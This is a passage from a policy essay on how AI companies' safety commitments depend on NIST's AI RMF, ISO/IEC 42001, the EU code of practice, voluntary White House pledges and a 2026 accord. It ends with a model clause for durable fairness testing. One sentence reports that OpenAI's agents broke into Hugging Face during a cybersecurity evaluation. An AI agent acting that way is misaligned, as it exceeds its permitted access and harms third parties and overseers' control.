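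The government's lawyers have also objected to the court's role, arguing in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) that one judge "has frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". This is partly true, because the panel can't recommend new vaccines while it can't meet.

These arguments justify new members better than they justify the way Kennedy chose them or the schedule that followed. The law lets an administration appoint advisers it prefers if the panel is fairly balanced, but Murphy concluded that Kennedy had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. The government didn't appeal Murphy's ruling against the January cuts. On May 29, 2026, the president then ordered the panel to bring the childhood schedule into line with an assessment the health department had already made. Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped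 vaccine committee* (2026) reports that he signed another order in August, calling for childhood shots to be spread over separate visits. If the president decides the answer first, the panel's advice seems to add little, whoever sits on it.

The EPA argued that its emissions reporting program doesn't improve air quality and that ending it would save businesses up to $2.4 billion. Reporting alone doesn't reduce pollution, but companies, investors and states use the data, and some of the savings would be offset by costs to those who have to buy substitutes or do without.

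### How far this carries over to AI

| Response | Who did it | Main cost | Equivalent for a company that cites the AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze to a date | Insurers | The list ages, and the pledge expires | Keep using version 1.0 |
| Switch to a professional body | Delaware, Colorado, New Mexico | New laws, and dependence on a private group | Adopt a standard from outside the government |
| Pool with others | Two alliances of states | Members must agree, and regions diverge | Write a shared framework with other companies |
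| Rebuild privately | Stanford, ERG and Watershed | Money, possible conflicts of interest and loss of compulsory data | Maintain an independent version of NIST's text or tests |

Freezing a federal reference at one version is easier for AI companies than it was for insurers. Version 1.0 is a finished document that needs no seasonal update, and US copyright law doesn't protect work by federal employees, so anyone may copy the text and keep it online. It will still become outdated, probably faster than a list of childhood vaccines, most of which have been in use for decades. A company that tied its program to the 2023 version, for example, would need its own rules for AI agents.

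The comparison with AI is weakest on switching. States could turn to the academy because it had tens of thousands of pediatricians as members and had long written vaccine schedules. AI has no licensed profession and no body with similar standing. ISO/IEC 42001 is the obvious candidate for a replacement standard, but it covers only how a company manages AI. If NIST cut its guidance on testing for bias, many researchers could write a replacement, but there is no single group whose version most customers would accept.

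The states in the two alliances are governments with their own health departments and a duty to the public, whereas AI companies that wrote a framework together would be writing rules for themselves. Their customers would have good reason to ask who else had taken part.

The emissions case is more relevant to NIST's center for testing frontier models than to the AI RMF. A university could maintain a successor to the framework cheaply, because the framework contains advice and no data. It could also hire the center's former staff, as Stanford hired the EPA's modeler. But the university would lack access to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, and it could test only the models that developers chose to share. NIST's center can't compel developers to share either, but a government request is harder to refuse than a university's.

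Most AI companies may do none of these things. Twenty-one states, all with Republican governors, kept following the federal vaccine schedule, even though the edits to it were much larger than anything the White House has asked NIST to do to the AI RMF. A company that loses at most four of the framework's 72 subcategories has little reason to pay for a replacement. It also sells to customers in states that kept the federal schedule and in states that didn't, and after the vaccine dispute, some of those customers would see a public break with a federal framework as a political statement.

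## Relying on ISO and other non-federal standards instead

A company that no longer wants its AI program to depend on NIST has one obvious alternative, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001:2023. No president can order ISO to remove text from it. But companies and governments have fought over ISO's texts before. In 2024, ISO added climate change to its management standards, 17 months before the White House told NIST to remove the subject from the AI RMF.

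### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so it covers how an organization runs itself and not how safe its products must be. Two private bodies in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published it in December 2023 under the title *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*. Its main requirements, in clauses 4 to 10, are that an organization assess its situation, make its leaders responsible, plan for risks, provide people and records, carry out the plan, audit itself and correct what went wrong. Companies certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, already know this sequence because both standards share the same clause numbers and much of the same wording.

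Clause 6 contains most of what is specific to AI. The company assesses its AI risks, decides how to treat them, and assesses how a system could affect individuals, groups and society. Annex A groups the standard's 38 controls under nine objectives, which cover areas such as data, system life cycles, suppliers and customers. Under these controls, a company might keep event logs, record where its data came from, or give staff a way to report concerns.

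Companies don't have to apply all 38 controls. Each company writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it needs and justifies what it included or left out. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* tells customers that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Two companies with the same certificate can therefore run quite different programs, so a customer should ask for the statement as well as the certificate.

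Switching to ISO/IEC 42001 would not replace everything NIST might delete. The standard lists fairness in an annex of possible objectives, which a company may adopt or ignore. Its impact assessment might lead Larkfield, the invented maker of loan-screening software, to test for bias, but nothing in the standard calls for comparing approval rates. Larkfield could also cite ISO/IEC TS 12791, which covers unwanted bias in machine learning, or write the test into its own policy.

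ISO/IEC 42001 cites NIST's AI RMF in a note about the roles people play over an AI system's life. Notes in ISO standards contain no requirements, so a revision of the AI RMF would not change what a certified company has to do.

### Who holds certificates, and for what

Private certification bodies, not ISO, inspect companies and issue certificates, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The auditor first reviews the company's documents, then checks whether staff follow them. Annual surveillance audits follow, and these are smaller than the full audit for each new certificate.

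Auditors examine only samples. The auditor EY CertifyPoint disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization" on its certificate for Google's quality management system, which falls under a different ISO standard. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, only in July 2025, six months after Anthropic received its certificate.

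The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, calls the standard AI's "first global trust mark" and lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the certificate holders. Oracle joined them in March 2026, according to *Advancing Responsible AI for Enterprise Customers* (Menhinick and Faini, 2026). The scopes in the table come from the companies' own pages, including OpenAI's *Security & privacy* and announcements by Microsoft and IBM.

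| Company | What the company says its certified system covers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its AI management system |
| OpenAI | Its consumer and business AI products and models |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot |
| IBM | The Granite language models |
| Oracle | Its AI services portfolio |

A company can truthfully advertise its certificate to a customer even if the certificate doesn't cover that customer's product. Someone buying an AI product that Microsoft's or IBM's certificate doesn't cover should check whether another certificate does. OpenAI's certificate has a much wider scope. Its security page names the 2023 edition of the standard, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't.

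### Why one government can't rewrite it

SC 42, a joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, wrote and maintains ISO/IEC 42001. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country. By September 2025 it had 49 participating members, which are expected to vote, and 26 observers, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). More than 800 experts take part in its work.

Under ISO/IEC's procedural rules (2026), a draft standard passes only if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. The United States has one vote, and if all 49 participating members voted, a draft would need 33 approvals, so 17 countries could block it. If the observers voted too, 19 negative votes out of 75 would be enough to block it.

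A government that wanted to change the existing text would have an even harder time, because 32 other countries would have to agree. It couldn't veto other countries' changes either. If a member keeps objecting to a draft, the committee's leaders must hear the objection and try to resolve it, but they may go ahead even if they can't.

The process also gives companies warning. Under the 2026 rules, members normally get eight weeks to comment on a committee draft, twelve to vote on the next draft and six for the final vote. That adds half a year to the time spent writing. The committee can sometimes skip the first or last step, but not the twelve-week vote. ISO and IEC can change these periods, and they seem to have shortened the final vote, which ran for eight weeks for 42001 in 2023, from October 6 to December 1, according to the cover of the final draft.

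ISO normally reviews each standard within five years of publication, so ISO/IEC 42001 is due for review by December 2028. Members then vote to keep the text, revise it or withdraw it. In September 2025, the working group responsible for 42001 listed an assessment of possible revisions among its plans for the next 36 months, which fits that deadline. NIST also promised a formal review of the AI RMF by 2028, so a company that uses both could face two new editions at about the same time.

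If an ISO standard were revised, companies would probably have a long time to switch. When ISO and IEC replaced the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 in October 2022, certified companies had three years to do so.

However, a new year in a standard's title doesn't always mean new content. European standards bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, and Slovenia published it in May 2026 as SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. SIST's *Information technology* (2026) gives the original, ISO/IEC 42001:2023, in its title. A compliance officer who saw "2026" on a supplier's certificate could easily think their own was out of date.

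### The American route into ISO

The American member of ISO is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit. A list from ANSI (2025) shows that another private organization, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, runs the group that develops American positions on AI standards. Companies and federal agencies, including NIST, sit on such groups. The White House can tell NIST's staff what to argue in those groups, but it can't cast the American vote at ISO.

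In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international organizations, but ISO and IEC were not among them. They aren't treaty organizations that the government joined, so a president couldn't end American membership with such an order. When ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, met in São Paulo in May 2026, it still listed the United States as a participating member and ANSI as the committee's manager.

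The AI Action Plan of July 2025 suggests that American pressure on standards bodies will increase. It criticizes burdensome rules and Chinese influence in international AI governance, and calls for the government to argue for American values there. ISO's voting rules allow this. China can do the same more directly because its ISO member is a government agency.

Americans also have some influence beyond voting. ANSI runs the secretariat of SC 42, and ISO lists Wael Diab, an American, as chair until the end of 2027. ISO's rules require a secretariat to set aside its national position. But the committee's leaders decide whether members have reached consensus on a draft, which can require a good deal of judgment.

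If the government pressed ANSI to give up the secretariat, ANSI would have to give at least 12 months' notice, and another country could take over. The text of ISO/IEC 42001 would stay the same. The main loss would be American influence on the next edition.

### How neutral ISO has been

ISO's voting rules protect better against one government than against one determined company. In 2007, Microsoft wanted ISO and IEC to approve Office Open XML, the file format behind .docx documents. Governments had begun to favor open formats, and a rival, OpenDocument, already had ISO approval. Ecma International, another standards body, submitted the format's specification of about 6,000 pages through a fast-track procedure.

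The draft failed its first vote in September 2007, when 53% of the participating members that voted approved it and 26% of all votes were negative. Several countries had become participating members shortly before the vote. In Sweden, a Microsoft employee had offered business partners marketing support if they joined the national committee and voted yes. Microsoft said the offer was against its policy, and the Swedish standards body annulled its own vote because one company had voted more than once.

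After a week-long meeting in Geneva and many changes to the text, the format passed in March 2008 with 75% approval and 14% against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but ISO and IEC rejected the appeals. The first vote did force real corrections, but Microsoft still met the approval thresholds by campaigning in many countries at once. The same thresholds protect ISO/IEC 42001 today, and large AI developers could run a similar campaign because they have offices and customers in many of the countries on SC 42.

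The US government lost the second dispute, which was over Simon and Speck, two compact ciphers the NSA had designed for small devices such as sensors. American delegates proposed them for an ISO encryption standard. Experts from allied countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, distrusted the NSA after Dual_EC_DRBG, the random-number generator with a possible back door. They also complained that the agency explained too little about how it had designed the ciphers. The NSA withdrew the weakest versions, but the encryption experts dropped the proposal in April 2018.

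ISO's rejection of Simon and Speck is good evidence that other countries can stop an American proposal. It is weaker evidence that ISO decides on technical merit, because nobody has publicly broken the full ciphers and the objections were partly about who designed them. The rejection also wasn't complete, since a different ISO and IEC committee published standards for radio tags that use both ciphers later in 2018. A company that hears "ISO rejected" something should therefore ask which committee rejected it.

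ISO's third test came from its own leadership. To carry out the commitment to climate action in its 2021 London Declaration, ISO passed a resolution that added two statements to 31 management system standards, including those for road safety, sustainable cocoa and adventure tourism. One is a requirement that an organization "shall determine whether climate change is a relevant issue". The other is a note that customers and other interested parties may have requirements related to climate change. ISO and IAF, then the international association of accreditation bodies, explained the change in a letter dated February 22, one day before the amendments came out (IAF/ISO, 2024).

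ISO/IEC 42001 isn't on the list of 31, but its first edition, published two months earlier, already contained both statements. Every company certified to it, including Anthropic and OpenAI, must therefore decide whether climate change is relevant to its AI management system.

The requirement is light, because a company may conclude that climate change isn't relevant. It mainly concerns how climate change affects the company's ability to manage AI, for example if heat waves shut down the data center that runs its models. Measure 2.12 of the AI RMF, which NIST may delete, covers a different subject, AI's effect on the environment. Larkfield could address the ISO requirement in a paragraph without logging any training runs.

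ISO and IAF defended the change by saying the standards already required organizations to consider every relevant issue. If so, the new sentence added little, and ISO singled out climate because of its own climate policy. Anyone who objects to the White House editing NIST's framework for policy reasons should be uneasy about this edit too, even if they agree with it. ISO's edit does less practical harm, because it only added a question, while the White House wants to remove guidance. But it shows that ISO's leaders can amend 31 standards at once without waiting for the five-year reviews.

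ISO is harder for any one government to control than NIST, but it isn't free of politics. A company that moves to ISO/IEC 42001 exchanges the risk of sudden changes by a president for the risk of slower changes by many governments, companies and ISO's own leadership. That is probably better for most companies, mainly because they get notice of changes.

### What a certificate leaves out

For a frontier developer, the most serious limit of ISO/IEC 42001 is that it sets no danger threshold for models, so certification can't replace thresholds like those OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for biological weapons.

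Customers also have to pay to read ISO/IEC 42001, and the 51-page standard can't be posted on the internet or a company intranet without permission (IEC, 2023). Anyone can download the AI RMF and check a vendor's 72-row map against it, but a small customer might have to rely on the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A vendor would also need permission to paste the standard's text into an internal handbook for staff.

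The slow pace of ISO standards is also a problem. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 before companies were running AI agents at scale, and a revised edition may not appear until 2029 or later. SC 42 has other projects that could help sooner, including standards on testing and on reporting AI incidents. But in its plans for five or more years ahead, one of its working groups listed a "potential AGI related topic" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work).

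### European standards and the code of practice

European standards can carry legal weight that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a loan or a job. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards that explain how to meet those duties. Once the European Commission recognizes a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't give them that presumption, even as a European standard.

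The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023, and CEPA reports that CEN and CENELEC published the first one, on quality management, in July 2026. According to Dhiman, the EU's institutions agreed in May 2026 to postpone most legal duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company that moved to European standards to avoid political changes would still face them, though in this case the EU changed the dates and largely kept the duties.

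For frontier developers, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more useful. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security covers severe risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. Signatories must define risk tiers and say what they will do when a model reaches one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

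The code is voluntary, but it has more force than most voluntary documents because developers can sign it to show compliance with binding duties under the AI Act. One weakness is that each developer still sets its own tiers. A change in European politics could also weaken the code, and American officials have criticized EU technology rules.

### Industry and insurance standards

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes reports on subjects such as testing models for biological risks, and its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Its guidance covers the right risks and can change quickly, but a member that cites it is relying on guidance it helps control. The guidance is therefore useful for technical methods but much less useful as proof that a developer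 is exercising restraint.

Insurers have a better reason to be strict, since they pay when something goes wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points to Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers founded in 1894 to address the new hazards of electricity, and recommends detailed standards of that kind for AI agents. Insurers could then ask whether a customer had passed an audit, and might require one for coverage. A company would then have a financial reason to keep a control covered by the audit, even if NIST deleted the matching guidance.

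The publisher of AIUC-1, an early private standard, updates it quarterly, which suits a technology that changes every few months. But a customer who accepts "the current AIUC-1" could be agreeing to four new texts a year from a private company. Such standards work best for losses that an insurer can estimate and afford. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes separate institutions for the worst cases, such as AI-assisted weapons or a loss of control over AI, including a mutual insurer for frontier developers and government backstops.

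None of these documents can do everything the AI RMF does. A company like Larkfield could get certified to ISO/IEC 42001, write its bias test into its own policy, and use European standards if it sells to European banks. A frontier developer would get more from the EU code and its own published thresholds. CEPA warns that small vendors may be unable to afford several sets of auditors and consultants. For them, an old copy of AI RMF 1.0 with a date on it may be the best option.

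| Document | Who can change it | How fast | Notice | Does it cover severe risks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | NIST, including on White House instructions | No legal minimum; no draft 16 months after the instruction | NIST must work with outsiders, but for no set period | It says development should stop if risks are unacceptable, without a threshold |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | National members, by two-thirds vote; ISO's leaders can prompt changes across many standards | Usually years; the climate amendments were quicker | Months of drafts and votes; three years to switch in the case of ISO/IEC 27001 | No threshold; the company sets its own criteria |
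| European standards for the AI Act | CEN and CENELEC; the Commission decides on recognition | Three years from request to first standard | Public drafts, then formal recognition | Mainly high-risk uses such as lending and hiring |
| EU code of practice | The Commission, with outside experts | About a year for the first version | Public drafts the first time | Yes, but developers set their own tiers |
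| Frontier Model Forum guidance | Member companies | As fast as members agree | None required | Yes, as advice |
| AIUC-1 | A private company | Quarterly | Regular schedule | Mostly insurable business losses |

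## Testing whether companies keep voluntary promises when politics changes

Moving a promise from NIST's framework to an ISO standard protects it from edits at NIST, but the company can still weaken it by rewriting its own web page. It may be more willing to do so once the government loses interest in the subject. Several AI companies have changed their promises since President Trump took office in January 2025, so there is some evidence on whether politics was the cause.

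Other things changed too, which makes the cause hard to identify. Suppose Larkfield, the invented maker of loan-screening software, stopped comparing approval rates a month after NIST deleted its guidance on bias. The timing would suggest that the deletion was the cause, but Larkfield might have lost a large customer to a cheaper rival that month, or the analyst who ran the comparison might have quit.

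Which safety work a company drops is often a better clue to its reasons than the timing. An administration that dislikes work on bias and misinformation gives companies a reason to drop that work, but no obvious reason to drop tests for biological weapons. A company under pressure from competitors would more likely drop whatever slows it down. Two other clues are whether the company had tied its promise to a government text and whether it restored the promise after people complained. Even with these clues, evidence from a few companies can't settle why promises were dropped. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements for governing AI, including the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, and warns that six cases can suggest patterns but can't establish causes.

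### How companies scored on their 2023 promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it) and researching societal risks such as bias.

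According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep these promises "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", so neither Biden's departure nor Trump's repeal of his executive order ended them. A company could now argue that California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act has, since nobody specified how much overlap is enough.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the wording of the eight commitments. A company earned a point for each indicator if documents it had published by December 31, 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

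The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%. OpenAI beat Anthropic by a single indicator, so the order at the top means little.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. The highest average, 92%, was for labeling AI-made images and audio, but many of the companies got those points without making models that produce either. That area was worth four points, the same as Apple's total score.

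The study's main limit is that it measures what companies disclose. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could have kept the others without publishing any evidence. It might also have a good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. A score of zero can therefore mean either that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. The scoring can also be generous. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

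All of this evidence dates from before Trump took office, so the study can't show the effect of the change of government, but it does provide a baseline. Companies published evidence for only about half of what they had promised while the White House that had asked for the promises was still in power, so follow-through can apparently be weak even without a hostile administration.

All 16 companies had made the same eight promises to the same White House, but some scored several times as high as others. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%. Differences between the companies must account for most of that gap, though some of it arises because the promises suited frontier developers better than companies that mostly use other people's models.

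Scoring the companies again on newer documents would show whether disclosure has fallen, but government decisions could also lower the scores. Every company earned a point for belonging to a consortium set up by NIST's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic earned points for sharing information with the government through agreements with the same institute. If officials ended the consortium or the agreements, companies could lose these points without having changed anything.

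### Anthropic's missing commitments

In early March 2025, about six weeks after Trump repealed Biden's AI order, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, reported that Anthropic had deleted its 2023 White House commitments from its website. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), the deleted text included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination.

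Anthropic appeared to be adjusting to the new administration. Trump had just ordered agencies to promote AI "free from ideological bias", and other technology companies were removing references to diversity from their websites. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the deletion "isn't a change in substance", that the company still followed the commitments and that it was working on a fix.

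Anthropic's later actions support Clark. In November 2024, before the deletion, the White House commitments were fourth in a list of eight on the page (Anthropic, 2024). They were back in the same place in the version dated August 28, 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). By then the White House had told NIST to cut three subjects from the AI RMF, so Anthropic had, if anything, more political reason to leave the commitments off in August than in March. Anthropic also kept a separate set of commitments to the Biden White House, on image-based sexual abuse, on the page throughout.

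The deleted text was a promise to the government, and Clark said the company still kept it. No government standard had changed, so the episode is better evidence that somebody has to watch these pages, since Anthropic explained the deletion only after the Midas Project complained.

Politics may have influenced what Anthropic added later. In July 2026, the page still listed research on discriminatory model outputs, but Anthropic (2026) had added "political evenhandedness" beside it. A chatbot maker could reasonably study this, and an administration worried about slanted AI would also want to see it.

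### OpenAI and persuasion

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, a beta version, tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, models acting on their own, and persuasion. OpenAI rated each from low to critical. The second version, published on April 15, 2025, has three tracked categories, which do not include persuasion.

OpenAI says its new framework is for capabilities that create "new risks of severe harm". Persuasion usually causes harm gradually and across many people, so there is a case for treating it separately. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. But under the beta framework, a high enough rating for persuasion could hold back a release, whereas rules for users mostly matter after a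 model is released.

Critics were divided about how much this mattered. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework without being required to. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules.

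The subject of OpenAI's change fits a political explanation fairly well, because testing how well a model changes people's political views is close to the misinformation work that the administration disliked. But OpenAI made the change three months before the White House told NIST to remove misinformation from the AI RMF, so that instruction can't have prompted it. The same update also let OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones, a provision about competition rather than political speech.

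### Anthropic's promise to stop

The largest retreat came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic dropped a promise from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the 2023 version, the company had promised to stop training a model, and not to release it, if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards.

Anthropic gave competition as its reason. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* in an interview quoted by Futurism that nobody would have benefited if the company had stopped training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argues in the policy itself, in a passage reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026), that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Anthropic now sets itself "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals and grades its own progress toward them.

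The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described this as part of a trend of frontier developers weakening their commitments as the profits at stake grow. It described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives everyone a reason to loosen them further. Anthropic is right that a unilateral pause wouldn't stop its rivals. But it also had rivals in 2023, and a promise to stop has little value unless the company keeps it when stopping would hurt its business.

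Anthropic had not tied its promise to stop to any NIST standard, so a change at NIST can't explain why the company dropped it. Politics may have mattered indirectly. If Congress had required every developer to stop under the same conditions, Anthropic couldn't have argued that it would be stopping alone. In that case, the lack of a law mattered more than any change to a voluntary standard.

Anthropic was resisting direct political pressure at about the same time. It wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which the Center for AI Safety notes has happened to no other AI company. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Anthropic therefore kept limits that the government wanted removed,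 despite serious consequences, but gave up a promise that it thought its competitors had made pointless.

### Two explanations

Two explanations of why companies keep voluntary promises lead to different predictions. The first is that companies made and kept their promises because the government expected them to, so they were free to back out when it stopped. The second is that companies keep the promises that customers, courts and their own judgment require, and a government standard adds little.

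| Question | If the government's standard held companies in place | If customers, courts and their own judgment did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well do companies perform while the government supports the promises? | Well, and about equally | Unevenly | Scores from 13% to 83% in 2024 |
| When do they weaken a promise? | After the government withdraws support | When competition, costs or laws change | Two changes soon after January 2025, one of them reversed; one in 2026 that the company blamed on competitors |
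| What do they cut? | Subjects that officials dislike | Whatever slows them down or costs too much | Bias (restored) and persuasion in 2025; the promise to stop in 2026 |
| Do they add safeguards that no government standard asks for? | Rarely | Yes, after incidents | OpenAI did in August 2026 |

The strongest evidence for the first account comes from the spring of 2025, when two companies removed politically awkward subjects within three months of the change of government. But Anthropic restored its text, and OpenAI had other reasons for its edit. The second account better fits the scoring study and Anthropic's 2026 revision.

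It also fits what OpenAI did in August 2026. The month before, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* bases its case for stronger safeguards on that incident and on early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" cybersecurity level in the company's own framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and therefore needed stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI wrote this threshold itself, so a change at NIST could not have removed it.

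Laws can also keep a subject in companies' safety documents after the companies lose interest in it. Anthropic's voluntary scaling policy has no threshold for manipulation, but the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote for SB 53 and other legal requirements covers "harmful manipulation", probably because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists that risk. This is much the same subject that OpenAI removed from a voluntary document in 2025.

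Still, companies' own judgment includes a guess about what the government will do next. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that people at leading developers told Axios in May 2026 that they were cooperating with a new White House effort on AI partly to avoid "more draconian steps". The same article says that in its first year the administration dismantled every meaningful AI safety effort it had inherited. A company that expected officials to return to the subject had a reason to keep its safety staff even while nobody in Washington was asking about them. If so, political support matters even under the second account, though more through the threat of regulation than through the text of any standard.

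Neither account has had a proper test. None of these companies had tied the promise it weakened to a federal standard that officials then revised, and NIST has not yet published the revision that would provide a test. The evidence also comes almost entirely from frontier developers. Watchdog groups compare old and new copies of these developers' web pages, and the developers' main policies hardly use NIST's text. A small vendor that adopted the AI RMF only because customers asked about it in questionnaires might behave quite differently. The second account is more convincing so far for frontier developers, but the question is open for ordinary enterprise programs.

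### The September 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, though later reports list xAI's parent company, SpaceX, instead of xAI. Five of the six had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not the accord.

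The overlap suggests that large developers will sign voluntary commitments for a president of either party, so a signature is weak evidence of what a company would do without being asked. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

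At first, the accord had no deadlines. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some on December 3, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
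| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These deadlines improve on the 2023 commitments, which were so vague that Wang and colleagues had to invent their own tests for whether a company had kept them. Anyone can ask on January 1 whether Meta has hired an auditor. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies have promised only to "aim" for the board meeting.

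More fundamentally, the companies have promised to meet a standard that doesn't exist yet. Each company sets its own "minimum internal standards," so all six could differ. They also have to hire their auditors a month before those standards are due. That order could be useful if the auditors help make the standards testable, but an auditor who is paid by the company and helps write its rules is not very independent when applying them.

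By the criteria used for grading citations, the promise is firmly worded but has no content. Outsiders may not be able to learn the content even in February, because the roadmap is the only item on the list that companies must announce. California could enforce a developer's new standards if the developer put them in the framework it publishes under SB 53. If the developer kept them in an internal document, its customers would know little more about them than about the White House's unpublished framework for testing frontier models.

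The accord is also a weaker test for some companies than for others. OpenAI began bringing in assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, so an outside auditor in December may not change much at OpenAI. A company that had no outside assessors in September and has a working audit by spring would be better evidence that a White House request can change behavior.

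How strict companies make their minimum standards may depend on whether they expect those standards to become law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation. A developer that thinks its own minimum could become the legal one has a reason to set it low, unless it wants a rule that smaller competitors can't afford to meet.

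## Writing and auditing a commitment that can survive a revision

How long a safety promise lasts depends partly on its wording. Larkfield, the fictional maker of loan-screening software, might write on its website, "Our fairness testing is aligned with the latest NIST AI guidance." If NIST deleted Measure 2.11, the AI RMF's only subcategory on evaluating fairness and bias, Larkfield could stop testing without changing that sentence.

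### Rewriting a weak clause

Larkfield could replace the sentence with the clause below. The numbers give the order in which to draft it.

> 1. Every quarter, Larkfield compares its models' approval rates by race, sex and level of education. If any group's rate falls below 80% of the highest group's, the head of risk decides within 30 days whether to change or withdraw the model, and records the reasons.
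> 2. This control draws on Measure 2.11 of NIST AI 100-1 (AI RMF 1.0, January 2023). Larkfield keeps a copy and sends it to any customer who asks.
> 3. A later edition may add to this control but removes nothing from it. Only a written decision by the board's risk committee can drop or weaken it.
> 4. The head of risk reviews each new edition within 60 days of publication. Larkfield adopts what the edition adds within 180 days, or publishes its reasons for declining.
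> 5. At least 30 days before it drops or weakens the control, Larkfield publishes the old and new wording side by side, with its reasons.
> 6. Larkfield also maintains this control to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and follow ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024.

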